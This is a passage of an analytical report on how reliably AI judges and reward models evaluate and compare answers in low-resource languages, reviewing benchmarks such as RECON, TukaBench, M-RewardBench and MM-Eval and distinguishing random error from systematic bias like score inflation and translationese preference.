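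All ten judges had a lower average correlation in the languages that Chang and colleagues class as low-resource (Bengali, Hindi, Telugu and Urdu) than in English, French and German. The gap ranged from 0.02 for GPT-3.5 to 0.13 for Llama 3.1 8B. Nine of the ten had their lowest correlation in Telugu.

This is evidence for premise 1, but it does not quite measure human agreement. RECON uses the same score for an item in every language, so the judges were not compared with Telugu readers' verdicts on the Telugu text. If a translation made an answer worse, a judge that rightly marked it down would correlate less with the fixed scores. RECON also does not measure how well Telugu readers agree with each other.

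The prompt also affected the gap between languages. When Chang and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a reference answer to compare with, its correlation rose from 0.77 to 0.78 in English but fell from 0.67 to 0.47 in Telugu. Llama 3.1 70B's correlation in Telugu fell further, from 0.49 to 0.21, while Qwen 2.5 72B's hardly changed. A judge's results with one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to its results with another.

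Chang and colleagues also ran an experiment that needed no human scores. They changed headlines in six ways, such as swapping a name or reversing a statement, and recorded how far each judge's score fell. When a statement was reversed, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell by 3.05 points in English but only 2.00 in Telugu. Averaged over the six changes, its score fell most in English (1.25), but it fell less in German (0.88) than in Urdu (1.01), Bengali (0.96) or Hindi (0.95). For this judge, this suggests an advantage for English over every other language rather than a steady decline from high-resource to low-resource languages.

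### Six African languages in 2026

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) checked judges on safety, which is closer to the harmlessness labels of Constitutional AI. Five language models answered the same 50 harmful requests in six African languages, giving 250 answers per language. Three native readers labelled each answer "refused", "jailbroken" (gives the harmful help) or "deflected" (off the point or evasive). Akinode and colleagues compared the judge's label with the readers' majority label, leaving out answers that received three different labels from the readers.

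The last three columns of the table show how often each judge matched the readers. The judges were OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 3.5 and Anthropic's Opus 5.

| Language | Answers that readers labelled "refused" | Three-way splits | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 3.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 62% | 10 | 79.8% | 75.3% | 72.0% |
| Hausa | 43% | 8 | 69.5% | 75.7% | 73.6% |
| Chichewa | 36% | 14 | 66.1% | 71.2% | 67.6% |
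| Yoruba | 27% | 13 | 60.6% | 67.3% | 69.0% |
| Igbo | 27% | 4 | 57.8% | 64.7% | 67.1% |
| Amharic | 15% | 36 | 57.0% | 62.6% | 60.1% |

Akinode and colleagues conclude that judges are less reliable in languages with fewer resources. They add that judges are less reliable in Amharic than its resources would predict, probably because it is written in Ge'ez, the only non-Latin script among the six languages.

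The mix of answers may explain much of the same pattern. GPT-4.1 agreed with readers most in the languages with the most refusals and least in those with the fewest. A refusal is easy to recognise, but judging whether a muddled answer helps a criminal takes a good grasp of the language. Agreement also varied with refusals across the five answering models. GPT-4.1 matched the readers on 71 to 72 percent of answers from the two models that refused about half the requests, but on only 60 to 62 percent from the three that refused a quarter or less. So the judge may have done badly in Igbo partly because more of the answers were hard to judge. This would not reassure a developer much, since a feedback model for Igbo would have to judge such answers too.

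Three-way splits, in which each reader chose a different label, help show whether low agreement comes from the judge or from disagreement among the readers. Igbo readers split three ways on only 4 of 250 answers, yet GPT-4.1 matched them less than 58 percent of the time, so the low agreement is probably due to the judge. Amharic readers split three ways on 36 answers, which suggests that the labels themselves were hard to apply. Counting these splits is a crude measure of disagreement, however, because it leaves out every answer on which two readers outvoted the third.

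The Amharic figures are even weaker than they look, because a program that labelled every answer "deflected" would have matched the readers at least as often as GPT-4.1 did. Readers gave that label to 63 percent of all the Amharic answers. Even if that share includes all 36 split answers, the program would have matched the readers on 57 percent of the rest, which was GPT-4.1's rate.

The set-up may have lowered all the figures, because the readers saw the English original of each request next to the translation, while GPT-4.1 saw only the request and the answer in the African language.

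### How often researchers check

Most studies that use a judge do not set out to test it. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* examines how often researchers check a judge before relying on it. Its search covered the ACL Anthology, a large archive of language technology papers, as of November 2025. Of 650 papers that mentioned model judges, 49 also matched a search for multilingual or low-resource work, and 33 of those used a model to evaluate text.

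| Check on the judge | Papers |
|---|---|
| Against human verdicts or gold labels, in at least one language | 23 |
| For consistency only | 2 |
| None | 8 |

Even the 23 papers did not all consult native readers, because some used gold labels, which are the answers a benchmark treats as correct. Some also checked agreement in the wrong language. Mendonca and colleagues (2024), for instance, built a dialogue judge for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only in English.

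Of the eight papers without a check, three judged text in low-resource languages. Duwal and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o as their only judge of Nepali and justified this by citing earlier work on how many languages it covers. Thakur and colleagues (2025) treated a judge's preferences as correct in 18 languages, including Telugu, Swahili and Yoruba. Okewunmi and colleagues (2025) had three models score answers in Yoruba but did not have people check the scores.

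The scores in these three papers may be accurate, but they aren't evidence that judges work in Nepali or Yoruba, because nobody compared them with anything. The audit also doesn't show how developers check their feedback models, since it covers published research and excludes papers that use models to label data. Its search covered only titles and abstracts, so it would have missed a paper whose abstract named Swahili without using a term such as "low-resource" or "multilingual".

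Existing checks probably give too favourable a picture, because researchers can run them only in languages for which they can find qualified readers. Akinode and colleagues left out Africa's least-resourced languages for this reason and warn that their results may understate the problem. The 33 papers in the audit cover no Indigenous American or Pacific Island languages, and only Maasai, Swahili and Yoruba from sub-Saharan Africa.

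These findings don't justify using judges only in English. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) argues that developers should test their choice of judge and prompt in each language, and warns against using its results to justify excluding low-resource languages.

### The case for trusting judges

Constitutional AI mostly uses judges to compare answers, which is the task they do best. On health and finance questions, GPT-4-32K agreed with Indian readers almost as well as the readers agreed with each other (its kappa was 0.02 lower), and OpenAI has long since replaced that model.

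The judge was weakest on pairs in which neither answer was good. When readers had found invented facts in both answers, the judge still picked a winner 87 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for readers. Such pairs may be common in low-resource languages, because the models that write the answers are weaker there too. The basic procedure of Constitutional AI has no option for a tie, although a soft label near 0.5 can serve the same purpose.

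Larger models tend to agree better with human scores. In Chang and colleagues' results, the large versions of Qwen and Llama both had higher correlations than the small versions in all seven languages, although Llama's improvement in Telugu was not statistically significant. The average gap between the high-resource and low-resource groups also narrowed, from 0.08 to 0.06 for Qwen and from 0.13 to 0.09 for Llama.

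Newer judges have narrowed the gap between African languages, but only partly by improving. The difference between a judge's best and worst languages fell from 23 points for GPT-4.1 to about 13 for Gemini 3.5 and Opus 5. Both newer judges agreed with native readers more often than GPT-4.1 did in Igbo and Yoruba, by 7 to 9 points, but less often in Swahili, by 5 and 8 points. Average agreement across the six languages rose only from 65 percent for GPT-4.1 to 70 percent for Gemini 3.5 and 68 percent for Opus 5. With about 240 answers per language, each language's percentage has a margin of error of roughly 5 to 7 points, so most of the changes in single languages are uncertain.

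These gains are small compared with the results on exam questions, where GPT-6.1 judged 95 percent of Swahili items correctly. Answering exam questions correctly is evidently not enough for a model to label harmful questions as native readers do. Opus 5 came out in July 2026, so the model's age does not explain its low figures.

It is unclear how much of the shortfall is due to language. Premise 1 makes a comparison with English, but neither Akinode and colleagues nor Watts and colleagues had readers label English answers. If Opus 5 also matched English readers only 70 percent of the time on such answers, the problem would lie in the task. To settle this, researchers would need to recruit a panel of native readers for each language, including English, and report how well the readers on each panel agree with one another.

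## Choosing the better of two answers

The feedback model in Constitutional AI picks between two answers instead of scoring them. Studies of scoring are therefore only indirect evidence of how reliable its preference labels are, because a judge can be good at one task and bad at the other.

### Four answers in Yoruba

Suppose a parent asks in Yoruba how to treat a child's fever, and a model writes four answers. Native readers and two AI judges score each answer from 1 to 10.

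| Answer | Readers | Lenient judge | Uneven judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: sound advice, with the signs that call for a doctor | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| B: the same advice without those signs | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| C: wait a week and see | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| D: give the child an adult dose of aspirin | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Average | 4.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 |

The lenient judge scores every answer 2 points too high, but it ranks all four in the same order as the readers, so it would choose correctly in all six pairs. The uneven judge is never more than 1 point off, and its average score is exactly right, but it gets two of the six pairs wrong because it scores B above A and D above C.

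Which judge is better depends on how the scores are used. If a developer keeps every answer that scores 5 or more, the lenient judge wrongly passes C, while the uneven judge makes no mistakes. For preference labels the lenient judge is better, because adding 2 to both scores does not change the difference between them. The uneven judge might do even worse than four out of six in training, since both answers in Constitutional AI come from the same model and are probably often close in quality.

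*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case much like the lenient judge. The reward model Skywork-LLaMA-8B picked the better answer in 93 percent of English safety pairs and 87 percent of Ukrainian ones. With the same cut-off score in every language, it accepted 23 percent of the English answers and 67 percent of the Ukrainian ones. For the loaded question "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?", the answer that challenged the premise scored higher in both languages. But the worse answer scored −4.51 in English, below the cut-off, and +3.57 in Ukrainian, above it.

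### M-RewardBench

In *M-REWARDBENCH*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) made the first broad measurement of how well models choose the better answer outside English. They started from RewardBench, an English test in which each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. They translated the items into 23 languages with Google Translate, then removed programming tasks that translate badly and items that depend on English, such as a request for words that rhyme with "moon". This left 2,869 pairs per language: 1,430 on reasoning, 736 on safety, and 703 from ordinary and difficult chats. In one Indonesian pair, the user asks for the best way to "destroy" an opponent at chess. One answer gives chess tips, and the other refuses to help hurt anyone.

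A model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it picks the better answer, so guessing scores 50 percent. Gureja and colleagues tested more than 20 models of three kinds and compared each model's accuracy with its results on the English test.

| Kind of reward model | How it chooses | Average drop | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative | A language model reads both answers and names the better one | 3 points | 6 points |
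| Classifier | A model trained on preferences gives each answer a number | over 8 points | over 13 points |
| Implicit | A model has had direct preference optimization, and each answer's score is how much more probable that training made it | over 8 points | over 13 points |

A feedback model that applies written principles is generative, so the smaller drop applies to its labels. Developers then train a reward model on those labels. This model is usually a classifier, so the larger drop matters when it scores answers in languages that were rare in its training data.

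The best generative judge's accuracy also varied less between languages. GPT-4 Turbo ranged from 81.9 percent in Persian to 85.2 percent in French, while Tülu 2 13B, an implicit reward model, ranged from 57.5 percent in Persian to 73.6 percent in German. Among the ten most accurate models, the average drop was about 6 points on both kinds of chat and on safety, but only about 2 on reasoning. On safety, which is closest to the harmlessness comparisons of Constitutional AI, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell 3.2 points and Llama 3.1 70B's fell 8.5.

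Close pairs were much harder to judge in a separate test, where models chose between two translations that people had already rated. The translations were between English and German or Chinese, in both directions. GPT-4o picked the better one in 93 percent of pairs made from the best and worst translations, but in only 72 percent of pairs with similar ratings. This difference is more than three times the largest drop for any generative judge outside English.

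Gureja and colleagues found that models tend to do better in languages with more data, as classified by Joshi and colleagues, but there are clear exceptions. Averaged over all the models in the published results, accuracy was 70.5 percent in Portuguese and 64.1 percent in Persian, although both are in class 4. Indonesian, in the lower-resource class 3, averaged 68.6 percent. Script may explain part of this, since the models did best in languages written in Latin or Cyrillic script.

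M-RewardBench also has no languages from classes 0 to 2, so it covers neither Swahili nor Yoruba. By the stricter definition of "low-resource", which leaves out class 3, it has no low-resource languages.

### What translated pairs measure

As with RECON, when a judge picks the wrong answer in a translated pair, the translation may be the cause. A poor translation can hide the mistake that made one answer worse, or add a mistake to the better one.

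Gureja and colleagues tested this by translating the pairs again with NLLB, a weaker translation model. Judges were 1 to 3 points more accurate on Google's translations than on NLLB's. Generative judges lost only 3 points on average, so translation could account for much of their drop. It is less likely to explain the drop of more than 8 points for the other two kinds of judge.

Gureja and colleagues also asked native speakers to choose between the translated answers. At first, the speakers agreed with the English label on 84 percent of Hindi pairs, 87 percent of Indonesian pairs and 80 percent of Spanish pairs. Gureja and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements to speakers choosing a helpful but harmful answer over a refusal, rather than to bad translation. Agreement rose to between 94 and 98 percent after the researchers filtered the pairs, discussed the disagreements with the speakers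 and corrected labels, so the later figures are not an independent check. Gureja and colleagues state that they used Google Translate, but Zhou and colleagues, who used the same test, describe it as professionally translated by humans, which would have weakened the objection.

Son, Yoon and colleagues (2024) argue in *MM-Eval* against translating whole sets of preference pairs. Their own test has 4,981 pairs in 18 languages, but only some of the pairs are native.

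| Part | Pairs | Languages | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1,970 | 11 | A model wrote right and wrong solutions in each language to questions from an existing multilingual test |
| Mixed languages | 1,203 | 7 | GPT-4o translated English prompts and answered them, native speakers revised the text, and GPT-4o put foreign words into the worse answers |
| Safety | 914 | 10 | Google Translate supplied the harmful requests and unsafe answers, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the refusals directly |
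| Language knowledge | 450 | 6 | Linguists and language teachers compiled words for questions on rhyme, spelling order and words that sound alike |
| Chat | 444 | 7 | People wrote and ranked the conversations |

Son and colleagues tested 12 judges and reward models. They counted a language as low-resource if it makes up no more than 0.1 percent of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Accuracy in these languages was 12.8 percent lower than in English for language knowledge and 18.4 percent lower for safety. The chat pairs, which are the most natural, don't include any low-resource languages.

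The safety result is hard to apply to Constitutional AI. GPT-4o chose the refusal in only 37.6 percent of pairs and GPT-3.5 in 7.8 percent, so both did worse than guessing. Son and colleagues suspect the models did badly because the requests came from a set designed to trick safety systems. The instructions may also have contributed, since the usual RewardBench prompt lists qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and detail but does not mention harm. A feedback model given a principle about harm might choose differently. The refusals were also more fluent than the machine-translated unsafe answers, so a judge could have picked the right answer for its style alone.

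Pairs written separately in each language may not be equally difficult. In mathematics, judges did better in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. Son and colleagues think this is because the model that wrote the solutions made more obvious mistakes in the low-resource languages. Translated pairs at least keep the content the same, so researchers can compare a judge's accuracy in another language with its accuracy in English.

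Son and colleagues argue that their test, MM-Eval, predicts practical performance better than RewardBench or M-RewardBench. They had five reward models choose the best of 32 answers to competition mathematics questions in many languages. The models' results closely matched their ranking on MM-Eval (R² = 0.85) but hardly matched their rankings on the other two tests. Five models are very few for such a comparison, and about 40 percent of MM-Eval is itself multilingual mathematics.

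The two designs probably err in different directions. Translation mistakes tend to make judges look worse outside English than they are. But translated English prompts leave out local subjects such as M-Pesa fraud, which a judge may know less about. Gureja and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test cultural preferences. A small gap on translated pairs therefore suggests that the judge understands the language, but is weak evidence of how it would choose on local questions.

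### Scores that move towards the middle

MM-Eval also includes a scoring test in 122 languages. The good answer is a proper reading exercise, and the bad one combines passages, questions and options from different exercises. In languages with fewer resources, good answers tended to get lower scores and bad answers higher ones. Prometheus 2, an open judge, gave one mixed-up exercise 1 out of 5 in English but 5 out of 5 in Amharic.

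Son and colleagues summarise this with a language consistency index. For each language, they take the gap between the average scores of good and bad answers and divide it by the largest gap in any language. The index is the average of these ratios. If a judge's gaps in three languages were 4, 3 and 2 points, its index would be (1 + 0.75 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.75. Proprietary judges scored about 0.8 or higher, while open judges and reward models rarely exceeded 0.6.

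This finding may help explain why earlier results conflict. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites four studies in which judges gave lower scores to text in low-resource languages, whereas Zhou and colleagues found higher scores. If scores move towards the middle, whether they rise or fall depends on how good the answers are.

When a judge chooses between two answers, a narrower gap between their scores is a more serious problem than a constant shift in both. The narrower gap does not reverse the order by itself, but a smaller error is then enough to do so. If a judge separates two answers by 4 points in English and by 1 point in Amharic, a 2-point error can reverse its choice only in Amharic.

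### The gap in 2025 and 2026

On translated pairs, the gap has shrunk to about 1 point for strong judges. *mR3* (Anugraha, Hung and colleagues, 2025) trained judges on data in 72 languages and compared them with other models on all three tests. The table shows the accuracy of six judges.

| Judge | English (RewardBench) | Translated (M-RewardBench) | MM-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 80.6% | 77.2% | 78.0% |
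| Qwen 3 4B | 88.0% | 84.5% | 80.1% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 89.7% | 88.5% | 84.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90.3% | 89.1% | 85.0% |
| Nemotron Multilingual 49B | 89.6% | 89.0% | 76.3% |
| mR3 14B | 90.8% | 89.2% | 86.1% |

Qwen 2.5 14B lost 3.4 points on translated pairs, and its successor of the same size lost 1.3. These results suggest that better general models narrow the gap even without being trained as multilingual judges. *CroCo* (2026) also reports that two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and a Skywork reward model, beat the 2024 results on M-RewardBench.

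A small gap between English and translated pairs is not enough to establish that a judge is reliable outside English. Nemotron was only 0.6 points less accurate on translated pairs than on the English originals, and its accuracy on the translated pairs nearly matched GPT-OSS-120B's. On MM-Eval, however, it was almost 9 points less accurate than GPT-OSS-120B. MM-Eval's pairs differ from those in RewardBench, so the MM-Eval column doesn't measure a gap with English.

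Evidence from languages with less data is scarce. *Relic* (2025) tests reward models in Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia, but its pairs are also translations from English, corrected by hand. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (Arabov and Khaybullina, 2026) compares judges' scores with those of native speakers in Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. The correlation was 0.33 to 0.46 for grammar and coherence. For correctness of the language it was only 0.16, which could be chance. The judges were tested on scoring, so they might have done better or worse at choosing between two answers.

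In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) translated 20 instructions by hand from English into six languages, including Yoruba, Hindi and Urdu. They avoided translated answers by having five models answer in each language. Annotators with native or near-native skills then chose the better answer, or called a tie, on five criteria. With a larger English set, this produced 2,205 pairs.

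The twelve judges did much worse here than on the older tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate, matched the annotators 68.8 percent of the time, and GPT-5 matched them 65.6 percent. A program that always gave the most common verdict would have scored 66.0 percent, mainly because annotators called a tie in 94.6 percent of the safety comparisons. Macro-F1, which gives equal weight to "A", "B" and "tie", separates the two judges from the program more clearly. Gemini scored 49.4, GPT-5 46.8 and the program 28.3.

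Mikhailov and colleagues found differences between languages that don't show in the overall figures, but these are hard to interpret because the annotators' habits differed too. When judging which answer sounded more natural, annotators called a tie in 2.5 percent of Hindi pairs and 95.1 percent of French pairs. A judge that applied the same standards in both languages could not match both groups of annotators.

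For premise 1, these results mean that a strong judge loses little accuracy when it chooses between clearly different answers in a language with plenty of data. They don't show how much it loses on close pairs in Yoruba, or on any pairs in languages with almost no data.

### When the order of the answers matters

A judge's choice should not depend on which answer it reads first. Order consistency is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the same answer after researchers swap their order. A judge that always picked the first answer would have an order consistency of 0 percent and an accuracy of 50 percent, since it would be right in one of the two orders.

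Position bias measures how much more often an answer wins when it comes first. A judge can have little position bias and still give inconsistent verdicts when the answers are swapped, if it favours the first position in some pairs and the second in others. Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges favoured the first position, and that the size of this bias varied across languages and criteria.

In a small study, *BabelJudge*, KC (2026) took ten reference answers in each of four languages and damaged them in five ways, for example by dropping sentences or changing numbers. The undamaged answer counts as the better one, so the method needs no human labels. KC gave the judge, a compressed version of Qwen 2.5 7B, every pair in both orders.

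| | English | Hindi | Arabic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.815 | 0.835 | 0.770 | 0.660 |
| Order consistency | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Right in both orders | 63% | 67% | 59% | 40% |
| Wrong in both orders | 0% | 0% | 5% | 8% |
| Choice changed with the order | 37% | 33% | 36% | 52% |

If the judge never called a tie, the last three rows can be calculated from the first two. When the judge changes its choice on a pair, it is right once and wrong once, so the pair counts as half correct. In English, accuracy is therefore 63 percent plus half of 37 percent, or 81.5 percent.

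In Swahili, the judge was right in both orders 40 percent of the time and wrong in both 8 percent of the time. KC compares this to flipping a coin, but a coin would score 25 percent on each. The judge was also less consistent in Swahili than in English, but its lower accuracy is enough to account for the difference, so this is not evidence of a separate weakness. If its mistakes in the two orders were independent, its accuracy would imply a consistency of 0.70 in English and 0.55 in Swahili, and KC observed the same fall of 0.15.

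Even this fall may be due to chance. With 100 pairs per language, the difference between English and Swahili would have a margin of error of about 0.14 if the pairs were independent. The true margin is probably larger because each reference answer produced ten pairs, so one unusually difficult answer could affect a tenth of the Swahili results.

The damage may also differ between languages. One method deletes capitalised words to remove names, but Hindi and Arabic have no capital letters. A small, compressed judge is also a poor guide to the models a large developer would use. In Mikhailov and colleagues' test, even the uncompressed Qwen 2.5 7B gave a usable verdict only 73 percent of the time. KC acknowledges that ten reference answers per language are too few for stable estimates. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) tests whether choices stay the same after both swapping the answers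 and changing the language. It uses a far larger sample, with 13,408 judgments from four judges, but covers only English and Chinese.

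## Random error and systematic bias

Two judges that are each wrong on 20 percent of pairs can produce very different training data if one judge's mistakes follow a pattern and the other's are random.

A judge's errors are random if they are unrelated to any feature of the answers. Some wrong labels then favour the longer answer and others the shorter one, so with enough labels they cancel out. A judge has a systematic bias if its errors favour answers with a particular feature, such as greater length. Collecting more labels from that judge only repeats the error. Premise 3, that training carries errors into the model instead of averaging them out, is therefore easier to defend if judges are biased than if their errors are random.

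### Two judges of Hausa

Suppose a Hausa speaker asks how to repay a debt on a small income. One answer suggests small instalments and adds the proverb *Sannu ba ta hana zuwa* ("Going slowly does not stop you arriving"). The other gives worse advice in stiff Hausa that reads like a translation from English.

Two hypothetical judges each compare 1,000 pairs of Hausa answers and get 200 wrong. One makes its mistakes at random, while the other is wrong whenever the better answer is the more idiomatic one.

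| Pairs | Number | Random judge wrong | Biased judge wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better answer is more idiomatic | 200 | 40 (20%) | 200 (100%) |
| Worse answer is more idiomatic | 200 | 40 (20%) | 0 |
| Both equally idiomatic | 600 | 120 (20%) | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 200 (20%) |

A researcher who has native readers' verdicts can tell the judges apart in three steps:

1. Choose a feature and keep only the pairs in which one answer has it and the other does not.
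2. Separate the pairs in which the better answer has the feature from those in which the worse answer has it.
3. Compare the judge's error rates in the two groups. Equal rates mean that the judge does not favour the feature or hold it against an answer.

Testing whether a judge is biased against idiomatic Hausa requires its error rate both on pairs whose better answer is idiomatic and on pairs whose better answer is not. If the judge is wrong on 30 percent of the first group, it may be biased against idiomatic answers, or it may be wrong on 30 percent of all Hausa pairs.

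The feature must also belong to one answer rather than to the pair. *Fairness or Fluency?* tests seven judges on exam questions in 15 languages and reports that they lost more accuracy outside English in the humanities and social sciences than in mathematics and engineering. The subject helps to predict a mistake, but it can't make a judge favour one answer because both answers are on the same subject.

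The test finds only biases that a researcher thinks to look for. Features also often occur together, which makes it hard to tell which one affects the score. If idiomatic answers are usually shorter, a judge that scores long answers higher will appear to penalize idiom.

In the 400 pairs that differ in idiom, the random Hausa judge picks the idiomatic answer 200 times, as often as the readers do, so its labels in a developer's data would neither reward nor punish idiom. The biased judge never picks the idiomatic answer, so its labels would reward stiff Hausa.

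The biased judge can even score higher on overall accuracy. If the better answer were the more idiomatic one in only 5 percent of the test pairs, the biased judge would score 95 percent and the judge with random errors 80 percent. A developer choosing by accuracy would then pick the judge that penalizes idiomatic Hausa.

### Inflated scores

In *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?*, Hada, Gumma and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-4's scores with those of native speakers on 7,373 texts in nine languages. A writing application had produced the texts by answering prompts, summarising documents and continuing passages. Three native speakers and GPT-4 rated each text on five criteria. They scored three of these from 0 to 2: how natural the language sounded, the quality of the content and how well the text did its task.

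GPT-4 gave most texts a 2, even when human readers gave lower scores or disagreed. In Portuguese and Chinese, the readers disagreed in 26 percent of cases, and GPT-4 almost never gave any of these a 0 or a 1. The table shows agreement over all five criteria as a weighted F1 score, where 1 is perfect agreement. The language classes are those of Joshi and colleagues, and class 5 has the most data.

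| Language | Class | Readers with each other | GPT-4 with readers' majority | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 5 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| English | 5 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Spanish | 5 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| Italian | 4 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| French | 5 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| Portuguese | 4 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| Chinese | 5 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| Czech | 4 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.07 |
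| Japanese | 5 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.13 |

Hada and colleagues conclude that the bias towards high scores is most evident in languages with non-Latin scripts, such as Japanese and Chinese, and in lower-resource languages, such as Czech. The evidence is stronger for script than for resources, because Japanese has the largest difference despite being in the highest resource class, and Italian has a small difference despite being in the same class as Czech. None of the nine languages is low-resource by the definitions used for Swahili or Yoruba.

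These errors are systematic. Most of the texts were good enough to deserve a 2, and a random mistake on such a text can only lower its score. Random errors would therefore have made GPT-4's scores lower than the readers' on average, but its scores were higher. Asking again would not have helped, since GPT-4 gave the same score and justification in all five repetitions of a prompt.

The cause is less clear. GPT-4 may have favoured its own writing, since it also powered the writing application, but this alone would not explain why Japanese differed so much from German. It may also have overlooked faults. When Hada and colleagues shuffled 10 percent of the words in each text, GPT-4 did not lower its language score for any Chinese or Japanese text written from a prompt. They suggest flexible word order in these languages as a possible reason, but this is a weak explanation for Chinese, where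 word order carries much of the grammar.

Overlooking faults can bias a judge's scores and also cause random error in its comparisons. The scores will be too high because the judge misses faults that should lower them. If it misses the faults in both answers being compared, it would give each a 2, leaving no basis for preferring one. Forced to choose, it might pick almost at random.

Zhou and colleagues gave the same answers in 23 languages to four prompted judges and four reward models, then compared the scores between languages rather than with readers' scores. The prompted judges' average scores differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between the highest- and lowest-scoring languages, on a scale of 1 to 5. Hindi and Hebrew scored highest, while Italian, French and Spanish were near the bottom. For the reward models, the rank correlation between a language's average score and its share of Common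 Crawl was −0.81, so languages with less text on the web generally scored higher.

Two other judges had the same tendency. On safety questions, GPT-4.1-mini's average scores differed by up to 0.63 points between languages, and Qwen3-32B's by up to 1.28. But Japanese was among the three languages GPT-4.1-mini scored lowest, whereas GPT-4 had agreed least with the readers in Japanese. Inflation in one language may therefore depend on the judge or the task.

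The score differences between languages are systematic, since the content was the same and many of the judges favoured the same languages. But without native readers, the experiment can't show whether the Hindi scores were too high or the English ones too low.

Zhou and colleagues suspected that models are more generous when they are uncertain. They measured uncertainty by how improbable a model found the words of an answer in total, then described each score as a sum:

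score = content + *β* × uncertainty + language baseline + noise

Here *β* is the number of points that each unit of uncertainty adds, and the language baseline is any difference that uncertainty does not explain. Uncertainty and reward scores, averaged by language, had a rank correlation of 0.81. Three other measures of uncertainty also rose with the scores, including how much a judge's verdicts varied when it reasoned through the same answer five times.

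Uncertainty did not account for the whole difference, because language still helped predict scores for all four reward models after the researchers controlled for uncertainty. Within a language, answers to which a model assigned lower probability did not consistently score higher, and in the two chat categories they usually scored lower. The evidence for uncertainty as a cause is therefore correlational. Languages with less data may have both higher scores and higher uncertainty without one causing the other.

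If a judge inflates the scores of all answers in a language equally, the inflation cancels out when it compares two answers in that language, but it would matter if one answer were in Hausa and the other in English.

### Text that reads like a machine translation

Translators call the unnatural style of translated text "translationese". In *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges prefer translationese to text written by people. If they do, real judges share the bias of the hypothetical second Hausa judge.

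The researchers took 200 items in each of 30 languages from Belebele, a reading test. Ten languages came from classes 4 and 5, ten from class 3 and ten from classes 0 to 2, including Amharic, Guarani, Khmer and Zulu. They made a machine version of each human text by translating it into another language and back again (back-translation). They kept the two versions within 5 percent of each other in length, so a preference for longer text could hardly affect the result.

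GPT-4o then chose between the two versions in both orders. Zhang and colleagues counted only consistent verdicts, in which it chose the same text both times:

severity = consistent verdicts for the machine text / all consistent verdicts

Suppose a judge chooses the human text in both orders for 120 pairs and the machine text in both orders for 40, and changes its choice for the other 40. Its severity is 40 / 160, or 0.25.

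GPT-4o's severity was very low in high-resource languages and much higher in low-resource ones. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a bias that grows as resources shrink, but random error could produce the same trend. Suppose a judge is not biased towards translationese and its errors in the two orders are independent. If it picks the better text 90 percent of the time, its severity will be about 0.01. Severity rises to 0.16 at 70 percent, 0.31 at 60 percent, and 0.50 if the judge picks at random.

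The same formula gives KC's judge a severity of 0 in English and 0.17 in Swahili, although the worse answers there were damaged texts rather than translations.

A severity above 0.5 would be good evidence that a judge prefers machine text, because a judge that guessed would choose it only about half the time. A judge with a severity below 0.5 chooses the human text more often, as did one that Zhang and colleagues trained in the ordinary way, whose severity was 0.247.

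The design also leaves out half of the test for bias, because the human text is always supposed to be the better one. In some pairs, the researchers added a factual error to the machine text, so choosing it is a clear mistake, but they did not add errors to the human text. A judge that was wrong more often when the machine text was worse than when the human text was worse would show a preference for machine text, even at a severity well below 0.5.

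Zhang and colleagues include high-quality translations among their "human" texts, so the comparison may be between a good translation and a poor one.

They propose two causes. One is closeness to English in the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers a model computes from a text at each layer. They measured how closely the direction of each text's representation matched the average for English text, then averaged this over the layers. The machine version won more often when it was closer to English than the human version was. However, an appendix describes the measure differently and reports a correlation in the opposite direction.

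The other proposed cause is predictability across languages. For each version, the researchers calculated how hard the text was for a model to predict, per token, given an English translation. They then divided the machine version's score by the human version's, so a ratio below 1 means the machine version was easier to predict. The ratios tended to be lower in the pairs that the machine version won.

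Both findings are correlations. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the bias begins when models learn mostly from English text and then from translated examples, but acknowledge that it is hard to trace to particular training data. A correction they designed around the two measures reduced severity, which fits their explanation but does not rule out others.

### Answers in English

*Fairness or Fluency?* comes closer to the full test for bias. Each pair consists of a right and a wrong exam answer, one in English and the other in one of 14 languages. The English answer is right in half of the comparisons and wrong in the other half, and the instructions tell the judge to ignore the language. The preference for English is the difference between two accuracies:

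preference for English = accuracy when the English answer is right − accuracy when the other answer is right

Suppose a judge is right 90 percent of the time when the English answer is correct and 70 percent when the Yoruba answer is correct. Its preference for English is the difference, 20 points. If each language has the correct answer in half the pairs, the judge chooses English in 60 percent of pairs instead of 50. A judge that made errors equally often in both cases would have a preference of 0.

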